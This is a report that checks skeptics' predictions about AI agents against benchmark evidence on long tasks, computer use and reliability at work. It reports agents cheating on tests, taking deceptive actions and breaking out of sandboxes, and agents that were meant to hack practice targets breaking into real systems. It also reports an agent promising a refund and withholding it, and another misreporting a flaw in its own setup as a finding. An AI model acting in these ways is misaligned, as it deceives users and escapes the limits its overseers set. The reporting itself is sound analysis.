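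A low ratio also doesn't show that errors have stopped compounding. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy. Its chance of success halves with each extra hour of task length on the hard ones, and with each extra 100 hours on the easy ones. Ord's model holds exactly for each kind, but across all the tasks the 80% horizon is 44 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. The ratio is low because, as tasks get longer, overall success falls quickly at first, when the agent starts failing the hard ones, and then slowly, because most of its remaining successes are on easy ones.

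Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure per minute were the same for all these tasks, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only 3% to 7% of them. GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so most of them probably came from something it couldn't do or had misunderstood, rather than from slips that could have happened on any task. This fits Marcus's explanation of why agents fail better than LeCun's.

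The two curves differ most on very long tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, Ord's model gives a 6% chance of completing a 48-hour task, while METR's corrected curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 30%. The 228 tasks can't show which is right, because none was longer than 30 hours. The curves also differ on the length of task the same agent can complete 99% of the time, which is about ten minutes in Ord's model and around 20 seconds on METR's curve. Neither figure deserves much trust, because METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

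Even if Ord is right about the shape of the curve, the failure rate is not fixed. On his model, a 500-fold longer horizon means a 500-fold lower risk of failure per minute of human work. LeCun's argument depended on that risk staying high enough to matter until somebody replaced the architecture.

### Carrying out a plan that is already written

METR's definition excludes long repetitive work, such as processing 500 invoices, though LeCun's formula should apply best to such work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be in execution.

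Under LeCun's formula, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement that barely changes a model's score on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of task it can finish.

But accuracy per step fell as the run went on, even in models that were almost perfect on the first step. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of each model's earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made next, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long records better but still made more mistakes when the record contained errors.

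So for these models the formula was too kind, because one error made the next more likely.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh instead of continuing a pattern. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while large models without reasoning failed after a few. Adding numbers is a very narrow task, and an agent could do it with a calculator. The experiment is useful mainly because it isolates a cause of drift that would be hard to identify in a more complex task.

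### Running a shop

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine. The task has no fixed end, which gives an agent more time to go astray. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy on its own, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens and the model can see only the latest part of the record, so the agent is allowed to keep notes.

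The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that failed. Typically the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine and drew the wrong conclusion. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed, saw the daily fee still leaving its account and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. The failures did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so lack of memory can't be the whole explanation.

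Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with an average balance of about $5,500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. The models stayed in business, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6 also told a customer that a refund was coming and then decided not to pay it. This was dishonest but hardly incoherent, since the agent was still trying to save money.

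Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The store lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Around April 1, it insisted it was a person and would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie.

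Anthropic described a second phase that December, with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and set procedures for checking prices before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas, and it was ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such trades. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. The test also covered only one shop, and its customers were colleagues trying to trip the agent up for fun, which probably made the job harder than running an ordinary shop.

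### Playing Pokémon

Pokémon became a test of persistence because it takes many hours but is easy enough for a child to finish. The player travels through towns and caves, trains creatures and defeats eight gym leaders before the final battles. An agent usually receives screenshots and presses buttons, and it keeps notes because the whole game doesn't fit in its context window.

In February 2025, Anthropic began broadcasting Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three gym leaders in Anthropic's own tests. During the broadcast, it spent more than three days in one cave. It misread the screen, walked into walls and returned to passages it had already explored, partly because it kept relying on notes that contained mistakes.

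Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May, after about 800 hours of play. An independent engineer had built its scaffold, which supplied map data from the game's memory and separate helpers for puzzles and route-finding. He also improved it during the run, so the success was partly his. A second run with a finished scaffold took half as long. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the record grew past about 100,000 tokens, and a false belief in its notes could lead it to pursue an impossible goal for hours. This looks much like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in models doing simple addition.

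GPT-5 completed *Pokémon Red* in August 2025, in about a third as many steps as o3 had needed. A year later Cotra counted her Pokémon forecast as met. The game is forgiving, because a player who loses a battle only loses some money and has to walk back, and almost no mistake is permanent. Under the two-state model of recovery, even an agent that often errs should succeed in such a setting. Pokémon guides are also widely available online. Finishing the game shows that an agent can find its way back to a goal over thousands of actions, but it is weak evidence of how agents would do at work in which one mistake is final.

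### Scoring the claims about long tasks

LeCun claimed that errors must make long outputs fail unless developers replace the autoregressive design. That claim has **not held up**, because models that still write one token at a time now complete technical tasks that take people about a week. A weaker reading, that success becomes less likely as tasks grow longer, is true in all of METR's data. This doesn't make his prediction partly right, since nobody doubted the weaker reading and it is equally true of people. LeCun later made an exception for programming and mathematics, which covers most of METR's tasks but doesn't change the verdict on his original claim.

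His reason, that success falls exponentially on very long tasks, is **not yet decidable**. Measured success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would under a constant risk of failure, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce this pattern. Researchers could settle the question by timing people on a few dozen tasks that take 50 to 200 hours and having the same agent attempt each task many times.

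The claim that agents lose track of long tasks was accurate for the agents of 2023 to early 2025. AutoGPT looped all night, and Claude got lost in a cave. Later agents disproved the stronger claim that no agent built on a language model could ever stay on course, by finishing games of thousands of steps and running a simulated business for a year. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, who had doubted agents for longer than most, conceded the point for certain kinds of tasks. The agents' remaining failures in the shops were mostly bad bargains and broken promises, which an agent can make without forgetting its task.

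## Whether agents can operate computers

Most of the long tasks that agents now finish involve code, commands and text files. But everyday work is often done in programs designed for a person with a mouse, and skeptics doubted that a language model could use them.

### How an agent uses a screen

The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task. The model replies with an action, such as a click or some text to type. The scaffold performs the action, waits a few seconds for the program to respond and takes another screenshot. Some scaffolds also send the accessibility tree, a list of the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen that programs maintain for blind people's screen readers. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, point out that no single view is complete. A web page's code can show what a button is for when the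 screenshot doesn't, but the screenshot shows the layout.

An agent that clicks a few pixels off can select the wrong appointment time. Buttons on websites move, and a pop-up can appear after the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks. Some of the information the agent needs isn't on the screen, such as a setting it changed earlier in another program.

### What the skeptics said about computer use

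In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the computer-use agents available in June 2025 "pretty bad". Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect reliable ones by the end of 2026. They imagined telling an agent once to do someone's taxes, after which it would go through email, shopping orders and work chats, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Patel said he would bet against that date because his own 50/50 estimate was 2028.

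Patel's doubts were mostly about training. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right, so training would be slow and expensive. Developers had the whole internet to train on for text, but nothing comparable for mouse and keyboard use. He expected "really cool" demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle a week-long project from start to finish.

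That October, Karpathy said in an interview that agents "just don't work" and "can't do computer use" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was judging them as possible employees, which is a higher standard than operating a single program.

In the best-known failure of the year, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes struggling with a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Newport retold the story and also cited Marcus's complaint that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

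Agents usually fail for reasons other than bad aim. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, most of them by agents from 2025 or earlier, and judged 122 to be the agent's own fault. Only 17 of those came from errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page went on showing "No Results". The counts are rough, because the two AI models that helped label the failures agreed only moderately about causes. Still, the agent that spent 14 minutes on one menu seems to have failed to detect that nothing had changed, though the story makes its problem sound like bad aim.

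### OSWorld and the human score

The main test of computer use is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Agents attempt its 369 tasks on a real computer running Linux. The tasks include duplicating two slides in a presentation and filling the background of an image with green. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the machine, such as the contents of a file, but not the steps the agent took.

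*OSWorld* (2024) reports that the best model at the benchmark's launch completed about 12% of the tasks, while computer science students who had not used the software before completed about 72%. The students' score fairly represents a capable beginner, but an office worker who uses the same programs every day would probably do better.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab repaired about 300 faults in OSWorld's tasks and checking programs. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports a top score of 60.76% on the repaired version. OpenAI's o3 scored at most 23% by itself but 56% inside an elaborate scaffold.

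The leading models passed the human score within the next eleven months. R&D World (2026) lists June scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has since scored 86.1%, according to Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks.

These scores mean less than they seem to. The median task needs only six steps, according to an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues that Epoch AI cites. In its own review, Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with short scripts. Often the hardest part was guessing what a vague instruction meant. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent must zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the checking program also accepts a zoom level of 10%, which makes the sheet unreadable.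 XLANG Lab also keeps editing the tasks, so part of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from the test becoming easier or fairer.

The objection about typed commands is now somewhat weaker. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, in a category for models that have no separate channel for running code. Such a model can still open a terminal on the screen, but only by clicking and typing. The best complete agent system reached 90.2%. If roughly a tenth of the tasks are faulty, the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement.

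### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators had already built a harder test. The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, working out the amount from messy receipts, checking email and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. If the records conflict, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another AI model.

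Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of them by inspecting the final state of files and websites. An AI model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits the occasion, and these checkpoints make up about 12% of the total score.

The strict score counts only tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passed 24 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 89% and a strict score of zero.

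OpenAI's much-quoted result is a partial score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access. The figure is almost identical to the human score on the first OSWorld, but the two have nothing to do with each other. Steel.dev collects both kinds of score where developers give them:

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
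| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | The benchmark's authors |

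Simular and Snorkel AI helped build the benchmark. The testers used different releases, graders and settings, so small gaps in the table aren't meaningful. But the systems with partial-credit scores near Astra's finished only about 30% of the tasks.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model a partial score of 89.3% on the newer OSWorld 2.1, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The table has no strict scores. Astra scored seven points higher than it did on version 2.0, though the model is the same, so some of the apparent progress between the versions comes from the test or the way Anthropic ran it.

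The agents in the *OSWORLD 2.0* paper failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result, and rarely because they couldn't work the controls. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. None of the models whose results the paper plots by task length finished a task that takes people longer than 163 minutes.

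Newer models also locate targets on the screen more accurately. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot in crowded professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Patel's worry about the small amount of practice data suggested that progress on this skill in particular would be slower.

On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. These results are weaker evidence of how well agents use graphical software, because it is the main tool in only about a third of the public tasks.

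### Websites that keep agents out

Agents sometimes fail at tasks they could do because a website blocks them. Many sites refuse automated visitors or show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. When XLANG Lab repaired the first OSWorld, it found that shopping sites and Google's search page were blocking agents, and that the car-rental site Budget.com had introduced CAPTCHAs. Dong and colleagues found the same problem in AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web. Of 23 recorded failures, they blamed five on the test environment. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and was shown a CAPTCHA.

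When an agent is stopped by a barrier that a site's owner put there on purpose, the failure is not evidence about the agent's ability to use a browser, and a better model won't necessarily get past it. A bank that sends a login code to the customer's phone, or a shop that requires the cardholder to approve a payment, will stop an agent until the user steps in. The agent's maker may stop it too. OpenAI warns that its safety checks can pause legitimate work until the user has reviewed an action.

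Benchmark designers mostly remove these barriers. XLANG Lab sent the agents' traffic through proxies, which hide where a visitor comes from, and replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with a less guarded one. In OSWorld 2.0, the email, banking and business sites are copies that the researchers host themselves. WebArena, a widely used browser test from 2023, also runs on copies. High scores on such tests show what an agent can do once it has access to a site.

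WebArena's checking programs also reject some correct work. Dong and colleagues examined 23 recorded failures and found that five were actually successes. In one of these, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations.

Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* provides the best evidence for live websites. The agents had to search, fill in forms, deal with changing pages and download files. Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5, the next best model. Browser Use is independent of Anthropic, but it makes the open-source scaffold that all the models ran in, so it has its own interest in a high score. Still, an 80% success rate on real websites is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can't use a browser.

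### Speed and cost

Based on simulations of the delays involved, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task and GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. The median time for a person on the full set of tasks is about 96 minutes. Part of the recent gain in speed comes from software around the model. On Mind2Web, a browser benchmark, Astra in an updated version of the Codex scaffold finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did before the update.

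The launch video is poor evidence of speed. It shows a person directing a computer by voice, in a scene that Fortune (2026) described as seamless but staged.

Long tasks were expensive when OSWorld 2.0 came out. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task and GPT-5.5 about $26. Since the user also pays for failures, each finished task cost around $350 with Opus 4.8 and $200 with GPT-5.5. Simular later reported $15.70 a task, or about $56 for each one finished, which is what a person on $35 an hour earns in 1.6 hours. That comparison leaves out the work of finding which tasks the agent got wrong, about seven in ten. On live websites, Claude Fable 5 cost $580.87 for 100 much shorter tasks.

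### Scoring the claims about computer use

The claim that agents cannot use ordinary software proved false. Karpathy's statement was too strong even when he made it, because the best system had completed 61% of the OSWorld tasks three months earlier. But he was right about 2025 by the standard he had in mind, which was an employee's work. Eight months after his statement, the best agent could still finish only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

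The claim that agents cannot use computers dependably has held up so far. Claude Fable 5 failed about one in seven of OSWorld's short tasks, and the best strict score on the long ones is 41.7%. A strict score above 90% on OSWorld 2.1, repeated over several runs, would be good evidence that agents have become dependable. Partial scores from late 2026 are high enough that this could plausibly happen soon.

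No prominent critic seems to have said outright that **agents cannot work at human speed**, though people who retell the drop-down story often imply it. That claim no longer holds for long tasks. Astra passes almost three-quarters of the checkpoints in less than half the time a person needs for the whole task, although the last quarter may be the slowest part.

Patel's bet against reliable tax agents by the end of 2026 is still open, with less than four weeks to go, but he will very probably win it. An agent that fails to finish more than half of its 1.6-hour tasks is unlikely to be dependable on a week-long one. His even-odds forecast for 2028 is also still open. An accountant could settle the matter by giving an agent one real company's accounts and checking the return it files.

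His forecast has held up better than his reasons for it. Long practice runs and a lack of recorded data did not keep progress slow, partly because developers paid for the missing practice. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments in which models learn to use a browser or Excel. Patel objected that people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Researchers could test that objection by giving agents software released after their training and comparing them with people who are also new to it.

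## Whether agents are dependable in real work

Claude Fable 5 fails one in seven tasks on OSWorld. That is a good benchmark result, but few people would keep a human assistant who failed that often. How much the failures matter also depends on whether the user can tell in advance which tasks will go wrong, and on what the agent does when it gets stuck.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

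For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Kapoor, Narayanan and four colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

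Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and asked each agent afterward how confident it was in its answer.

To score repeatability, they took the share p of tries that succeeded on each task and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

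An agent scores 1 if it succeeds at a job five times out of five, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. It also scores 1 if it fails all five times, because it is still predictable. The group wanted a measure that would not rise automatically with accuracy.

Reliability improved only slightly in 24 months by the group's overall measure, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another try. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a problem. Most agents coped well when a tool crashed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request.

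The newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though those reports don't help its user decide which results to check. The models' ability to tell likely successes from likely failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

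An agent's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, as GPT-5.5 shows. Princeton's public tracker gives it an accuracy of 62.8% on one benchmark and 79.5% on the other. Its predictability scores, which are one minus the Brier score, are 0.80 and 0.84. A model that always reported its own average success rate as its confidence would have scored about 0.77 and 0.84. Used without adjustment, GPT-5.5's confidence therefore predicted success hardly better than a constant would have, though it may still have ranked its answers in a useful order while being too confident overall.

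The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the group defines reliability. AI Productivity reported early results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% for accuracy on GAIA and 75.7% for reliability, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.5% and 81.6%. The group has since corrected its description of the consistency measure, so the exact reliability scores may have changed. Most customers would consider Opus 4.5 far more reliable, because it completed more than three times as many tasks. The group's definition suits an engineer deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, but slow progress by that definition doesn't mean users see as many failures as they did in 2024.

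A related objection is that if agents become accurate enough, users may not care that the few remaining failures are unpredictable. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the researchers reply that unattended, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Confirming even 99.9% accuracy would take about 3,000 independent tries without a failure, far more than most buyers could run.

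They also acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their evidence is also limited because they used one scaffold for each benchmark and the newest models they tested came out months before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

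### Everyday chores

The best recent evidence about errands comes from ShellBench, released on November 24, 2026 by the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind an open-source agent. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that ShellBench's 100 tasks include reconciling expenses, answering long email threads, booking venues and sorting files. The designers modeled the tasks on more than 10 million anonymized interactions between people and agents.

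As Rubio-Licht (2026) explains in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, the requests are short and the workspaces are realistically messy. An agent may have to work through emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. Some of the records are out of date, and some workspaces contain malicious instructions planted for the agent to find.

The testers ran 12 models in five scaffolds and graded 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra did best but completed only 62.5% of the tasks. Across all the models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check.

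Astra's score of 62.5% is well below what the best agents achieve on OSWorld's short tasks, and the difference probably comes as much from the untidy files and brief instructions as from the chores themselves. A person given the same one-line request and a folder of outdated receipts would also sometimes get it wrong, so a human score would make Astra's easier to interpret. But the tasks resemble what people delegate, and there were enough runs that bad luck is unlikely to explain the result.

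Some inconsistency remains even when tasks aren't messy. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often chatbots get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score, 92.4%, went to a model from one of DeepMind's competitors. The exam tested chatbots answering questions, not agents doing jobs. An agent has more chances to make mistakes, but also more chances to catch them, because it can check its work before it finishes.

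### Work that an employer would accept

The research group Epoch AI tested agents on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. Graders scored the agents' work on each task against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

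Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean agents are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements the agents met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it.

When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent was competent enough to run the experiment and produce a result, but it did not check whether its own setup had caused that result.

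Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the employee standard on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% while Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

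The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other faults harder to fix, because an agent that rates its first draft as the best available has no reason to revise it.

"None on any task" is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once agents master it, only tasks they fail will remain. Two Claude models also matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analyzing a data center. The graders were judging work that they or their colleagues do for a living, so they were well qualified but perhaps a little strict.

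Agents scored very low on paid work in 2025. The Remote Labor Index tested them on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In his August 2025 review, Marcus cited failure rates from TheAgentCompany, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark that simulates a software firm.

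The Remote Labor Index counts whole projects that a client could accept, while Epoch's percentages give credit for parts of a task, so the rise from 2.5% to 82% should not be read as a year's progress. If only whole tasks are counted, Epoch's result is zero. The 2025 scores are too old to be good evidence about the agents of late 2026, but they matter for judging what Marcus predicted about 2025.

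### Tasks that call for judgment

Employees make some decisions that no program can mark as right or wrong. METR included tasks that require such decisions in the measurements that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

The result is less clear than the headlines suggested. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can be sound but still not one METR would want to run. On that reading, agents have improved at a task that calls for judgment but have not yet produced a design METR would use.

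Another task had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR had already used similar material, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings, in one of the five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release (METR 2026). A low score on such a task is hard to interpret, since thoughtful people also disagree about which philosophical arguments are good. The failure to design useful tests is better evidence, because the judges were the people who would have used the tests.

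METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had found the same pattern in the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally early in the year. When progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment or anticipating what an opponent would do.

### Work inside the AI companies

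OpenAI reported in November that its models performed worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. This supports Naam's argument that METR's chart exaggerates what agents can do at work, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Naam's most striking comparison is between an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours and one of 12 minutes at OpenAI. It overstates the gap because the longer horizon is an estimate for the best AI available on September 1. When he compares estimates for the same models, the gap is smaller but still large, at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

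Naam also responds to the objection that some tasks employees assign may be impossible, in which case the agent gets the blame for a failure nobody could have avoided.

Impossible tasks could matter a great deal, because an 80% horizon leaves so little room for failure. Suppose a fixed share of tasks at every length is impossible, and that success on the rest follows METR's curve with roughly the slope it has for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon then shrinks as follows:

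| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, relative to no impossible tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 18% | 2% |
| 20% | 0 |

If 18% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would explain a gap larger than 33-fold. It seems unlikely that so many were truly impossible, but 18% is plausible if it includes tasks that employees described too vaguely. Failures on those tasks should count partly against the agent, because a good colleague would have asked what was wanted.

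The objection is weaker against Naam's point about growth. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. The objection could explain the slow growth only if employees were assigning harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improved. They may well have been, since people who find that an agent can handle small jobs usually try it on bigger ones.

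Naam had little data from Anthropic, whose agents may be ahead. On November 5, METR published a heavily redacted report on AI's effect on research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing research work.

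This is compatible with Naam's short horizons. Researchers who split their work into pieces of ten or fifteen minutes, check each result and throw away the bad ones can gain a lot from agents they would never leave unsupervised for a day. The company data therefore suggest that agents can't yet do long research jobs unsupervised, but they don't show that agents are of little use to researchers.

### Keeping to the assignment

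A dependable agent also has to stay within what its user asked for and tell the truth about the result. METR reviewed internal agents and found that on hard tasks they "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Overreaching actions include breaking out of a closed environment or using resources the agent was not supposed to have. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

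How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker of cheating in its safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test scenarios are not a random sample of office work, so ordinary users should not expect these rates. But the range makes it hard to defend any general claim by skeptics or enthusiasts about how honest AI agents are.

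Agents also exceeded their permitted scope when they weren't being tested for cheating. In several cases in 2026, agents that were supposed to attack practice targets got into real organizations' systems.

These incidents refute some of the skeptics' claims and support others. To break into a server, an agent has to find a weakness, work out a sequence of steps and recover when one of them fails. Critics had said language models could do none of this dependably. Such an agent does little to support Marcus's 2025 description of systems that bungle the accounts because they only imitate the words of competent people, but it is good evidence for his later claim that nobody should trust agents with open access to the internet.

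The causes of cheating are more mixed. Finding a test's hidden answers takes some skill, but METR saw agents do this when tasks were hard. More capable models may therefore cheat less on today's tasks, because they can do more of them honestly, but still cheat on tasks that are too hard for them unless developers also train them to admit failure. Whatever the cause, a false report is worse for the customer than an honest failure, because the customer may not discover it until after it has caused harm.

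### Scoring the claims about dependable work

Marcus predicted that agents would be "far from reliable" throughout 2025, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". The evidence from that year supports him on general work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in July the best system completed 61% of OSWorld's short tasks. Both results fit even the strong reading of his prediction, that every agent on sale would fail at least a fifth of ordinary tasks.

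The forecast is hardest to judge for coding agents. Programming is not a very narrow use, so a dependable coding agent on sale in 2025 would have counted against the forecast. Coding agents were popular and useful by the end of that year, but the Princeton group points out that coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their work before it takes effect.

Coding agents' failure rates are better evidence of unreliability than the fact that companies review their code, since companies also review code written by people. GPT-5 had an estimated 80% success rate on METR's technical tasks that would take a person 25 minutes. An employee who failed one short job in five would not count as reliable, so Marcus's prediction holds for programming even without his exception for narrow uses. The prediction is hardest to judge for the last six weeks of the year, when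 new models made coding agents much better, but even then the programmers who praised them were still directing the work.

The forecast held. It deserves some credit for difficulty because Altman had suggested that agents might join the workforce that year, but it was not bold, since a forecaster who always expects no change would have predicted the same.

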